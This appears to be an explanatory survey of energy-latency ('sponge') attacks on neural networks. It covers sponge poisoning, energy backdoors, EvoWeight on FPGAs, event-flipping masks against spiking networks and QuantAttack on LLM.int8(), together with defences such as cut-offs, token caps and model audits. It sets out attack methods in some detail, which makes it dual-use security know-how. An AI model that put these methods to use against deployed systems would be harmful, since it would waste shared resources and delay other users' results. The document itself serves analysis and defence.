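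The running times don't show a slowdown for this model either. After the first ten rounds, the clean MobileNetV3 took 2,229 seconds at 6.3 watts, and the poisoned one took 2,033 seconds at 7.1 watts. Denser activations would not make a network faster, so a more likely explanation is that the phone throttled its processor less during the second run, which would have raised the power and shortened the time. The results give only one figure for each setting, so they can't show whether the 2.3 per cent difference in energy exceeds normal variation between runs.

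It is also unclear whether either phone skipped multiplications by zero. As evidence that mobile chips do, Wang and colleagues cite the Exynos 9820, a Samsung processor whose neural-network unit ran about three times as fast when 75 per cent of the weights were zero. But the phones had Snapdragon processors, and the Samsung speedup came from zeros among the weights, which sponge poisoning is not designed to remove. If the Snapdragon processors carried out every multiplication, sponge poisoning would be expected to leave energy use nearly unchanged, as it did.

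te Lintelo and colleagues cite another phone test, by Paul and Kourtellis, in which sponge poisoning lengthened inference by 13 per cent on average and drained the battery of low-end phones 15 per cent faster. These increases are larger than those in the readings above, but they need a replication that also records power and establishes what the processor skips.

### Federated learning on FPGAs

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits a developer can reconfigure after manufacture, for example to build an accelerator for a particular network. In *EvoWeight*, Akram, Meyers and colleagues (2025) attack such accelerators through federated learning. The attacker sends crafted updates that make the shared model draw more power on the honest participants' devices. Participants encrypt their updates to protect their data, which also makes it harder for the server to notice a malicious one.

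Power rose by up to 17.41 per cent with no effect on accuracy. Inference took 2.31 per cent longer, and throughput fell by 4.75 per cent. If the largest power increase coincided with the longer inference time, each inference would use about 20 per cent more energy (1.174 × 1.023). When both the server and the participants fine-tuned the model, power still rose in nearly every training round, by up to 15.4 per cent.

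Power rose much more than time, so the main cause was probably more switching in the circuits rather than more computation steps. This could happen on an accelerator that uses gating, as Eyeriss does, or on one that skips nothing but draws more power when more bits change. In his thesis, *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, Meyers (2026) describes data-dependent power consumption as a general source of information leaks from FPGA accelerators. The thesis includes the EvoWeight experiments, so it is not an independent replication of them.

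### Pruning models for wearable sensors

Developers often prune models for small devices, which might also reduce the effect of sponge poisoning. Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* with networks trained to recognise activities such as walking from smartphone motion sensors. They applied sponge poisoning to 10 or 100 per cent of the training samples, then removed 10 to 50 per cent of the weights or units.

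The researchers report that energy use and running time increased with the share of poisoned samples, and that removing 10 per cent of the units significantly reduced both while keeping accuracy similar. Pruning weights preserved accuracy better than removing units did, and reduced running time more.

Although the models were meant for wearables, the tests ran on a desktop computer with an NVIDIA RTX 4070 Ti SUPER graphics card. The researchers estimated energy with the CodeCarbon software package, and some readings were so small that they appeared as zero. Even the clean, unpruned model's starting energy readings differed slightly between runs. The advantage of pruning weights is also hard to explain on this machine because, as Gu and colleagues note, ordinary GPU software does not automatically skip scattered zeros.

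Pruning also made the clean models use less energy, so a drop in a poisoned model's energy use doesn't show that pruning removed the attack's effect. Suppose a chip skips zeros among both weights and activations, and poisoning raises the share of non-zero activations from 50 to 90 per cent. If pruning then sets half of the weights to zero, the clean model does 25 per cent of the multiplications and the poisoned one 45 per cent. Both do half as many as before, but the poisoned model still does 1.8 times as many as the clean one. Pruning closes this gap only if it mostly removes the units that the attack activated.

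### Access, effect and evidence

The attacks differ in what they require and in how well researchers have tested them. Sponge images are included for comparison.

| Attack | Access needed | How long it lasts | Reported effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge images | Sending inputs; model parameters for the L-BFGS method | While the attacker keeps sending them | 1–3% more energy | Simulator, small difference on a CPU |
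| Sponge poisoning | Training updates | Until someone repairs or replaces the model | Up to 57% more energy | Simulator; phone tests with conflicting readings |
| SkipSponge | Parameters of a finished model and a few pictures | Until someone restores or repairs the model | 1.4–13.1% more energy | Simulator only |
| Energy backdoor | Training, then inputs with the trigger | Stays in the model, but works only with the trigger | At most 14–16% above clean inputs for two models | Simulated estimates |
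| EvoWeight | Participation in federated learning | Through nearly all rounds, even with fine-tuning | Up to 17.41% more power, 2.31% more time | FPGA accelerators, one research group |

A smaller effect on every input can waste more energy than a larger one that needs a trigger. If a trigger adds 15 per cent to an input's energy use, it must appear in one of every five inputs to match a SkipSponge edit that adds 3 per cent to all of them. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker who wants to choose when the attack takes effect, for example to slow down a system when it has little time to respond. The slowdown works only if the accelerator saves time as well as energy on zeros.

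## Spiking networks and adaptive precision

Skipping zeros is optional for an image classifier, because it doesn't change the classifier's answer. Two other kinds of system vary their work with the input by design. Spiking neural networks compute only when a signal arrives, and some quantised networks choose the precision of each calculation according to the values involved. If vulnerability to energy attacks depends on how a system saves work, an attacker should be able to make both use more energy.

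### Spikes and synaptic operations

At each time step, a unit in a spiking network, usually called a neuron, either sends a spike or sends nothing, whereas a unit in an ordinary network outputs a number such as 0.37. The neuron keeps a running total called its membrane potential. Each incoming spike adds the weight of its connection to this total, and a little of the total leaks away at every step. When the total crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a spike.

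Suppose a neuron's firing threshold is 1, each incoming spike adds 0.4, and 10 per cent of the total leaks away per step. Three spikes in a row bring the total to 0.4, 0.76 and 1.08, so the neuron fires. With two silent steps between consecutive spikes, the same three spikes bring the total to 0.90, so the neuron does not fire. The work that an input causes therefore depends on the timing of its spikes as well as their number.

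Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth, do almost nothing until a spike occurs. The chip then delivers it to every neuron that the sender connects to. Each delivery is one synaptic operation, and it needs only an addition because a spike has no size to multiply by. The usual estimate of the energy for one input is

SynOps = Σ<sub>*n*</sub> *c*<sub>*n*</sub> × *s*<sub>*n*</sub>

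*E* = SynOps × *e*

where *c*<sub>*n*</sub> is the number of connections leading out of neuron *n*, *s*<sub>*n*</sub> is the number of spikes it sends, and *e* is the energy per synaptic operation, 23.6 picojoules on the first Loihi chip. A neuron with 500 outgoing connections that fires 10 times causes 5,000 synaptic operations, or about 0.12 microjoules.

Energy is thus proportional to spike traffic, the total number of connections that spikes travel along. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) reports that spiking versions of VGG16 fired more often after pruning but used less energy, by an estimated factor of up to 8.6, because each spike had far fewer connections to travel along. One network with 99 per cent of its connections removed was only 14.3 per cent active. If that is the share of all possible spikes, an input could in principle increase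 the number of spikes sevenfold. The possible increase is much smaller for ResNet-18, because 87 per cent of its values are already non-zero.

An attack could also eliminate the energy savings that motivate using a spiking network. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) estimates that ordinary networks use between 1.78 and 12.61 times as much energy as their spiking counterparts, assuming 4.6 picojoules for each combined multiplication and addition and 0.9 for each addition alone. For the spiking network with the smallest advantage, an input that raised the number of operations by a factor of 1.78 would eliminate the savings. The estimate leaves out data movement and chip design, which may give neuromorphic hardware a larger advantage in practice.

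### Flipping events in a recording

Spiking networks suit sensors that also produce events. An event camera records an event whenever a pixel's brightness rises or falls, rather than capturing frames. A recording is therefore a long table of zeros and ones, mostly zeros, with one entry for each combination of pixel, direction of change and time step. Spyridon Raptis and Haralampos-G. Stratigopoulos attacked networks of this kind in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (July 2026).

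An attacker can't nudge a binary entry by a small amount, only flip it. Raptis and Stratigopoulos get round this by giving every entry *x* an adjustable value *m* and calculating

*x*′ = *x* + (1 − *x*) × *m* − *x* × *m*

The program changes a zero to *m* and a one to 1 − *m*, then rounds the result, so *m* = 0.7 flips both values and *m* = 0.2 leaves both unchanged. The network receives only the rounded recording, but the program ignores the rounding when it calculates how to adjust *m*, because the rounded value wouldn't indicate whether to raise or lower it.

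The program adjusts all these values to minimise a weighted sum of three terms. The first adds up, over all neurons, the difference between the number of time steps and the number of spikes the neuron fires. The second is the reciprocal of the spike count for the class the network originally chose, so minimising it raises that count and helps preserve the prediction. The third penalises large numbers of flips. The attack succeeds only if the network still predicts its original class, even if that was wrong, and does not take noticeably longer to settle on it.

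The shortfall term counts every neuron equally, however many connections it has. This may explain why the attack raised spikes by a factor of 1.87 on one network but synaptic operations by only 1.50. The extra spikes must have come largely from neurons with fewer connections. For zero-skipping chips, Krithivasan and colleagues gave more weight to layers that use more energy. Weighting neurons by their number of connections might similarly make this attack waste more energy.

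Computing a separate set of flips for each recording is slow, so the researchers also made a single universal mask for all recordings. They used 10 training recordings per class to calculate which flips would, on average, bring neurons closer to constant firing, then turned the result into a binary mask. The attacker XORs each recording with this mask, which flips every entry where the mask has a one. For example, the recording 0, 1, 0, 0 and the mask 0, 1, 1, 0 give 0, 0, 1, 0. Making the mask took about a minute on an NVIDIA A100 GPU.

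The tests used three networks and three datasets. NMNIST contains handwritten digits recorded with an event camera, SHD contains spoken digits converted to spikes by a model of the inner ear, and IBM DVS Gesture contains hand gestures. The table gives averages over the full test sets.

| Recordings and attack | Spikes | Synaptic operations | Predictions unchanged | Accuracy | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
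| NMNIST, per sample | 1.87× | 1.50× | 99.5% | 98.2% → 97.7% | 3.40 → 5.06 mJ |
| NMNIST, universal | 1.39× | 1.19× | 91% | 98.2% → 90.2% | 3.40 → 4.04 mJ |
| SHD, per sample | 1.80× | 1.61× | 99.9% | 76.2% → 76.1% | 0.059 → 0.093 mJ |
| SHD, universal | 1.33× | 1.24× | 73% | 76.2% → 65.8% | 0.059 → 0.073 mJ |
| Gesture, per sample | 2.46× | 2.60× | 98.5% | 86.7% → 85.2% | 8.98 → 22.22 mJ |
| Gesture, universal | 1.05× | 1.09× | 89% | 86.7% → 81.1% | 8.98 → 9.79 mJ |

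The per-sample attack largely met its own conditions, flipping about 1 per cent of the entries or fewer and changing hardly any predictions. However, finding the best flips for each gesture recording took about four minutes, far too slow to alter a live stream.

The universal mask preserves predictions much less well. Raptis and Stratigopoulos left out the protective term when they made it because recordings of different classes would pull the mask in conflicting directions. On SHD, the mask changed more than a quarter of the predictions. On NMNIST, it also delayed the network's decision by about 42 of 300 time steps, despite the aim of leaving the timing unchanged.

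The mask adds about 45 per cent as many spikes as the per-sample attack on NMNIST, 41 per cent on SHD and 3 per cent on the gestures. The paper reports that the mask delivers 43 to 74 per cent of the attack's spike inflation, but it compares total spikes, including those that a clean recording produces anyway.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos consider the mask the realistic threat, since an attacker could install it once in a sensor driver or imitate it with a light in the camera's view. Tampering with a driver requires access to the device, which is much more than the ability to send inputs. A light doesn't require that access, but it is harder to get right because an event camera barely responds to steady light and the mask specifies flips at particular time steps. The light would therefore have to flicker at set times after the start of each recording. The study did not try this with a real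 camera.

### From operation counts to battery life

Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated the energy in these results by counting synaptic operations in software and multiplying the count by 23.6 picojoules, the energy per operation on Loihi. They leave measurements on the chip to future work. They acknowledge that the estimate omits static power and the energy for updating membrane potentials. If the attack left both unchanged, including them would make the relative increase in energy smaller.

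At one gesture per second, the universal mask would add about 70 joules a day, or 7 watt-hours a year, which averages 0.8 milliwatts on top of an estimated 9 milliwatts for clean recordings. If the sensor and the rest of the chip drew another 20 milliwatts (an invented figure), the device's total consumption would rise by less than 3 per cent. If an attacker could prepare the recordings in advance, the per-sample attack would raise it by 46 per cent under the same assumption.

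The numbers are close to those from earlier work on ordinary photographs. Krithivasan, Sen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency attacks on spiking neural networks*, presented SpikeAttack, which alters the photographs before software converts each pixel into a random train of spikes. Brighter pixels produce more spikes, so the attacker can still make small changes to the brightness. According to Raptis and Stratigopoulos, SpikeAttack multiplied the number of spikes by about 1.7 to 2.5 and left more than about 95 per cent of predictions unchanged. The networks and data differ too much to rank the two attacks, but the similar increases suggest that the weakness doesn't depend on how the spikes are made.

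An attacker can also make the neurons fire more readily without changing the input. Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe EOS, a 2024 attack by Yang and colleagues that repeatedly accesses nearby memory to flip bits in the stored firing thresholds. Lower thresholds let ordinary inputs cause more spikes, much as raised biases leave fewer zeros after a ReLU.

### Outliers and higher precision

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and allows faster arithmetic. An 8-bit format has only about 255 evenly spaced levels, and the largest number in a group usually sets the spacing, so one outlier can make all the other values less precise. For the values 0.5, −1.2 and 60, the levels are about 0.47 apart, so −1.2 becomes −1.42. Without the 60, the levels would be 0.009 apart and the rounding error would be negligible.

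LLM.int8(), a method that Dettmers and colleagues published in 2022, handles outliers separately. The input to a layer is a table with one row for each token and one column for each feature. For every such table, the software does the following:

1. It finds the columns that contain at least one value with a magnitude above a threshold, usually 6.
2. It multiplies those columns by their weights in 16-bit precision, and quantises all the others to 8 bits before multiplying them.
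3. It converts the 8-bit results back to 16 bits and adds the two parts together.

Dynamic quantisation of this kind has to repeat the search for every input because the outliers may fall in different columns. Static quantisation fixes the format in advance, so it does the same work for every input of a given size.

*QuantAttack* (Baras, Zolfi and colleagues, 2023) builds images that produce as many outlier columns as possible. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. One large value in any patch sends the whole column, including the entries for all other patches, to 16-bit arithmetic. The attack pushes the four largest values in each column towards 70 if they are below the threshold. A second loss term keeps the network's class scores close to those for the original picture.

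The experiments ran two vision transformers, ViT and DeiT, with Hugging Face's version of LLM.int8() on a GeForce RTX 3090 graphics card. The table compares the attack images with clean ones. The universal perturbation could change each pixel by up to twice as much as the other perturbations.

| Image and network | 16-bit multiplications | GPU time | Energy | GPU memory | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
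| Sponge image, ViT | 1.2× | +1.6% | −0.9% | +0.9% | 88% |
| Sponge image, DeiT | 1.6× | +2.6% | 0.0% | +6.3% | 58% |
| QuantAttack, ViT | 16.8× | +8.8% | +6.9% | +17.2% | 90% |
| QuantAttack, DeiT | 5.3× | +9.0% | +5.5% | +29.1% | 89% |
| Universal QuantAttack, ViT | 3.1× | +3.0% | +3.7% | +2.5% | 73% |
| Universal QuantAttack, DeiT | 2.3× | +3.3% | +2.6% | +12.4% | 81% |

Unlike the results for spiking networks, these come from a physical device. The percentages are more reliable than the absolute energies, because the paper gives 299,800 millijoules and 20 milliseconds for a clean image on ViT, which would mean a power of about 15 kilowatts if both figures applied to one image. The paper also reports "1681% more outliers", but the count rises from 237 to 3,990, which is 16.8 times as many, or about 1,580 per cent more.

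Baras and colleagues found new outliers only in the last three of ViT's 12 blocks, which is why the rise in time is small compared with the rise in outliers. In the earlier blocks, normalisation shrank the values before they reached the multiplications. Removing the limit on visible changes made the image look like noise and raised time by 25 per cent, energy by 12 per cent and memory by 70 per cent. On four other models, including the speech recogniser Whisper, the attack raised time by 0.2 to 4.9 per cent and energy by 2.3 to 9.3 per cent.

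Images made for one of the two transformers had practically no effect on the other's running time. Images optimised for both networks together slowed both by 7 to 7.5 per cent. An attacker therefore needs a good idea of which models the target might be using.

A single malicious image can increase the resources used to process other people's requests. When a server processes several images together, LLM.int8() stacks their rows in one table, so an outlier in one image makes it process that column in 16-bit arithmetic for every image. One malicious image raised memory use by 11.7 per cent in a batch of two, but by 3.5 per cent in a batch of 16. Larger batches already contain natural outliers in many columns, so the attacker can add fewer.

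Static quantisation would prevent the extra resource use, but it leaves accuracy more vulnerable to attack. When Baras and colleagues dropped the requirement to preserve predictions, their images reduced accuracy to 10 or 11 per cent under two static methods, compared with 20 to 26 per cent under LLM.int8(). LLM.int8() processes outliers at higher precision, which uses more resources but also limits the loss of accuracy.

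### One perturbation for every input

Raptis and Stratigopoulos call their mask the first universal sponge attack on the forward pass of any class of neural network. The forward pass is the calculation that takes an input through the layers to the output. They argue that a dense network's forward pass is difficult to attack universally because the number of multiplications hardly depends on the input. They cite Phantom Sponges, which uses one perturbation to make an object detector produce many overlapping boxes. This slows the clean-up step after the network. Its makers had also tried to slow the network itself, but failed.

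The argument holds for software that carries out every multiplication, but there it also rules out attacks tailored to a single input. It doesn't hold for a chip that skips multiplications by zero. Krithivasan and colleagues raised the simulated running time on such a chip by up to 59 per cent. They made a new perturbation for each picture, so they didn't show that one perturbation would work for all pictures, but the operation count doesn't rule that out.

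The claim to be first is also too broad. In 2023, the universal version of QuantAttack raised the measured resource use of the forward pass in two ordinary vision transformers. The number of multiplications stayed the same, but more of them ran at 16 bits. SlowFormer, from the same year, increased the number of multiplications. *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) describes SlowFormer as a small patch, for example 64 × 64 pixels, that an attacker pastes in the same place on every picture.

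SlowFormer uses a patch to attack transformers that save work by dropping unimportant tokens. In A-ViT, one such transformer, each token receives a score in every block, and the network stops processing the token once its scores add up to a threshold just below 1. With a threshold of 0.99, the network stops processing a token that scores 0.4 per block after three blocks. If the patch lowers the score to 0.08, the total after 12 blocks is 0.96, so the network processes the token in all 12. SlowFormer reports operation counts but no power measurements.

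Raptis and Stratigopoulos set aside attacks on networks that can stop early because those attacks exploit a special feature of the network. The same reasoning would exclude SlowFormer, but it would also exclude their own attack, since sending spikes only when a threshold is crossed is a special feature too. Their mask may still be the first universal sponge attack on spiking networks, a narrower claim they also make.

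### When an optimisation is exposed

Goyal and colleagues state that an optimisation is open to attack if it ties the amount of computation to smooth signals that depend on the input. Smooth signals make the search easier, but they aren't essential. Genetic algorithms found texts that require heavy computation without them, and hash table collisions don't involve them at all. An optimisation is open to attack if its saving depends on values that the input can change. This includes savings based on zero activations, spikes, outliers and token scores, but not those based on zero weights or static quantisation.

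Meeting the condition doesn't mean that an attacker can remove the whole saving, as the results for ViT and the DenseNets show. But Gu and colleagues note that an attack can sometimes make a system that adapts to its input use more resources than the corresponding fixed system. LLM.int8(), for example, still has to search for outliers and add two sets of results even when an attacker has left it few columns to process at 8 bits.

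## Limiting and detecting the extra cost

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a simple defence in their 2021 paper. Before deploying a model, the operator measures how much time or energy it uses on ordinary inputs and sets a cut-off above that range. If an input reaches the cut-off, the system stops processing it and returns an error.

### A cut-off with numbers

The table applies this to the WMT16 English–German translator and the image classifier ResNet-18, using the simulated energies from the same paper. The translator's cut-off is three times the average energy for ordinary sentences, and the classifier's is three standard deviations above the average for photographs.

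| | Translator | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input, average | 1,572 mJ | 51.7 mJ |
| Sponge example | 48,446 mJ | 53.4 mJ |
| Cut-off | 4,715 mJ | 53.3 mJ |
| Share of the sponge's energy saved by stopping | 90% | 0.2% |

The cut-off suits the translator because the energy used by ordinary sentences varies by at most about a third of the average, so hardly any should reach three times the average. An attacker can still make a request use three times the ordinary energy before it ends in an error, compared with 31 times without the cut-off.

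These inputs are all 15 characters long. A service that also accepts long documents should raise the cut-off with the length of the text, or a short sponge text could use as much energy as the longest document. Some honest users will still get errors, for example when they send chemical names or write in a language that the tokeniser covers badly.

A cut-off is nearly useless for the classifier. The network has almost finished by the time a sponge picture reaches the cut-off, so stopping saves 0.1 millijoules and loses the answer. The cut-off would also reject genuine photographs. On ResNet-18, the 100 densest of the 50,000 photographs that Müller and Quiring tested had slightly denser activations on average than optimised sponge pictures. A camera that takes 30 frames per second and loses one frame in 500 would lose about 5,000 frames a day. A real power reading can also easily fluctuate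 by more than the 3 per cent that the operator is trying to detect.

A cut-off also offers little protection against a poisoned model. If the operator sets it by measuring energy use on ordinary inputs to that model, the measurements already include the waste.

### Caps on tokens and other work

For text, counting tokens is more dependable than measuring time or energy, because the count doesn't change with the processor's temperature. Capping input tokens limits the encoder's work, and capping output tokens limits the number of decoder passes. Many operators could set the output cap much lower than they do. Most public translation models allow 500 to 600 tokens, but the longest translation in the United Nations documents mentioned earlier had 97, so a cap of 100 would have cut none of them short.

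Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit what enters a computationally heavy stage, from emission caps, which limit what leaves it. In text generation, a cap on output tokens is both, since each token requires one pass through the model. In an object detector, the network proposes many overlapping boxes, and a clean-up step compares them and keeps the best. Capping the boxes that enter this step limits the number of comparisons, but capping the boxes that leave it usually doesn't, because common software makes all the comparisons before discarding the surplus.

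The best measurements of an admission cap come from TrackShield, a defence for software that follows objects from one video frame to the next. The SlowTrack attack fills such software with false objects. Gu and colleagues report that caps on the number of objects admitted to the matching step cut tracking time under attack from 139.90 to 12.62 milliseconds. In a different tracker, however, a slow step ran before the caps and still took 10.85 of the total 10.94 seconds. An attacker can respond to a cap by moving the extra work to a stage without one.

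An enforced cap on output length is more reliable than asking a language model to be brief, because the model may ignore the request. A cap also doesn't depend on recognising malicious prompts, so an attacker can't get past it by disguising them, as they might with a filter. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on reasoning models that evaded the detectors it was tested against more than 98 per cent of the time. However, a cap also cuts off legitimate long answers, and an operator has to set it without knowing how hard the next question will be.

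The attacker can still send many requests that each stay just below the cap. Rate limits that count requests don't prevent this, so an operator could instead give each customer a budget of tokens or computing time. If the attacker used many accounts, the operator would have to limit the total for everyone. Gu and colleagues describe a test of such a limit on a cloud service that processes difficult inputs for smaller devices. During a flood of requests from many false identities, the limit cut the time within which 99 per cent of ordinary requests finished from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. However, the service also rejected 52.1 per cent of legitimate requests from unregistered users, up from 2.8 per cent without the limit.

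### Designing for the worst case

Shumailov and colleagues recommend designing for worst-case performance where a late answer is dangerous. This is practical for many image classifiers. On ResNet-18, no picture can raise the simulated energy by more than about 13 per cent, so an engineer could allow for that much more. A translator with a limit of 200 tokens would need about 31 times its average energy for short sentences, so it makes sense to lower the limit first. The spare capacity means higher prices or heavier batteries for legitimate users.

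If the bound is right, the attacker can't exceed it without finding something the engineer left out, such as activations that no longer fit in the chip's memory. Shumailov and colleagues suggest using sponge examples routinely in safety tests. These tests can show that an allowance is too small, but not that it is large enough, because a better search might find a worse input.

### Watching activations and queries

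A zero-skipping chip has to find the zeros anyway, so it could report activation density with little extra work. Density also separates attack inputs from ordinary ones better than energy does. On ResNet-18, attack pictures made with L-BFGS raised the density after the ReLUs by 15 per cent and the simulated energy by 3 per cent. Gu and colleagues list density monitoring as a defence and credit it to Müller and Quiring, who compared the densities of different pictures but did not build or test a monitor.

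An alarm on single pictures would have the same trouble with naturally dense photographs as an energy cut-off. Averaging over many pictures should work better. The simulated energy of photographs on ResNet-18 has a standard deviation of about 1 per cent, so the standard deviation of the average over 1,000 independent photographs would be about 0.03 per cent. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off once about 3 per cent of the pictures were sponges. An attacker could stay below that level, but would then add less than 0.1 per cent to total energy use. Consecutive frames from a real camera are similar, though, and nightfall or fog could set off the alarm without any attack.

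An operator can also look for repeated or similar queries. Müller and Quiring note that a service could easily detect a repeated picture, so they add slight random variation to their nearly blank pictures. A detector that compares pictures approximately might still group them together. Detection is most useful against an attacker who searches by trial and error, since a genetic algorithm sends thousands of texts that share pieces. It does not catch the first use of a text that the attacker developed on a private copy of the model, and an attacker can also spread the search over many accounts. Detection affects honest users too, because the service has to keep records of their queries, and a fixed security camera that sends nearly identical pictures all day could trigger the detector.

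### Auditing a supplied model

No input filter can detect sponge poisoning, so a customer who buys or downloads a model should test its energy use as well as its accuracy, using the customer's own data and the chip that will run the model. A test on a graphics processor that performs multiplications by zero instead of skipping them would not show the extra energy use. The result means little without a baseline, such as the energy use of a model of the same design from a trusted source.

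Training a comparison model costs money, and a strict limit may exclude unpoisoned models with few zeros. An attacker can still pass the test with weaker poisoning or a backdoor. If a model fails, rejecting it is safer than relying on repair or pruning, which worked on only some models.

### When extra cost becomes a failure

A large increase in one part of a system can be harmless, and a small one can cause a failure. Gu and colleagues use a simple model to show why. If the attacked stage normally takes a share *f* of the total time *T*, and the attack multiplies that stage's time by *A*, the total time grows by the factor

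1 + *f* × (*A* − 1)

The system misses a deadline *D* only if

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1) / *f*

SlowTrack, for example, made the tracking stage 453.8 times as slow on average but the whole camera pipeline only 28.4 times as slow. By this formula, tracking normally took about 6 per cent of the pipeline's running time.

The outcome also depends on the system around the attacked stage, including how it handles late results. An existing cap may stop the extra work but cause a missing answer instead of a late one. Delays can also build up in a queue and may affect other users who share the processor.

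The same formula works for energy. Suppose a battery-powered sensor spends 30 per cent of its energy on classifying pictures and lasts ten days (both figures are invented). Sponge pictures that add 3 per cent to the classifier's energy use add 0.9 per cent to the total, which shortens the battery's life by about two hours. A poisoned model that adds 57 per cent, the largest increase in the simulations, shortens it by about a day and a half. The sensor has no deadline to miss, but the loss accumulates until someone recharges the battery. With a 20 per cent energy reserve, the sensor would still last ten days in either case. An attacker who can trigger the sensor may do more harm by making it take twice as many pictures, which adds 30 per cent to the total.

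Suppose a vehicle's camera software takes 50 milliseconds to process a frame, including 30 for the classifier, and a new frame arrives every 60 milliseconds. The attack that raised energy use by 1 to 3 per cent would bring the total to at most 51 milliseconds, even if the classifier's running time rose by the same percentage. The sparsity attack by Krithivasan and colleagues, which multiplied simulated running time by up to 1.59, could raise it to about 68 milliseconds. If the software processed every frame in turn, it would then fall about 8 milliseconds further behind with each frame, or almost half a second after 60 frames. If frames arrived every 100 milliseconds instead, each result would still be about 18 milliseconds later than usual, but the delay would not build up.

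The consequences depend on the fallback. Gu and colleagues cite a driving simulation in which SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95 per cent of cases. Shumailov and colleagues point to draft safety standards under which a confused self-driving car slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver. This may prevent a collision, but it also lets an attacker stop the car.

A translation service is the most exposed of the three, because the model accounts for nearly all of its computation and customers share that model. Suppose that an ordinary request takes 0.1 seconds and five arrive every second, so the processor is busy half the time. A sponge text that takes 24 times as long occupies it for 2.4 seconds. One such text every five seconds adds only 4 per cent more requests but raises the load from 50 to 98 per cent, so other customers wait in a lengthening queue. Cutting off each sponge text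 after 0.3 seconds would keep the load to 56 per cent.

### Requests processed together

That calculation assumes the processor handles one request at a time, as Shumailov and colleagues did. They call their single-sample attacks a starting point and suggest that later attacks could use inputs that interact with each other. Commercial services usually process requests in batches, which changes who the attack harms.

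Suppose a batch contains seven requests that need 10 output tokens each and a sponge text that needs 200. If the software returns the whole batch together, all eight customers wait for the 200 tokens. Many current language-model servers instead let a new request take the place of a finished one. The sponge text then occupies one of the eight places for as long as 20 ordinary requests would, while the other seven places continue to serve other customers. It also takes up more memory as its output grows. Gu and colleagues cite tests of an attack called Fill and Squeeze on such servers, in which long outputs alone did less damage than direct pressure on this memory and on the scheduling of requests. A shared server therefore needs to limit how much memory each customer can occupy, as well as the length of outputs.

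Batching tends to weaken attacks that reduce the number of zero activations, because the ordinary requests in a batch already remove much of the energy saving from skipping zeros.

### How official lists describe the threat

Vassilev and colleagues give energy-latency attacks their own entry in the NIST taxonomy, NISTAML.014, under availability violations in predictive AI (systems that classify or estimate). The list for generative AI has no such entry. The availability violations listed there are data poisoning and two kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in the text that a model reads. This omission fits the evidence poorly, since the largest measured increases come from models that generate text. A June 2025 notice on the taxonomy's publication page reports an error on the index page that contains these entries, to be corrected in a future revision.

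The MITRE catalogue to which Shumailov and colleagues helped add sponge examples was then the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and later became ATLAS.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, addresses a broader problem in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The entry covers any language-model application that lets users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences. It includes floods of requests, oversized inputs, queries designed to need a lot of computation, copying a model through repeated queries, and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the victim's cloud bill. Its references include work on sponge examples.

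Some of OWASP's recommended remedies, such as input size checks and rate limits, are weak against a short sponge text. Timeouts and per-request resource limits are more effective. The OWASP entry doesn't specifically recommend capping output tokens, although this is the most direct limit on the largest effect.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of risks for language model applications in August and mapped the risks to the NIST and MITRE frameworks. According to the security company Invicti, unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, and the entry now focuses on requests that cost an attacker little but the victim a lot, including those that make reasoning models use excessive resources. Because the list covers only language model applications, it excludes attacks that reduce the number of zero activations in an image classifier, which the NIST entry covers.
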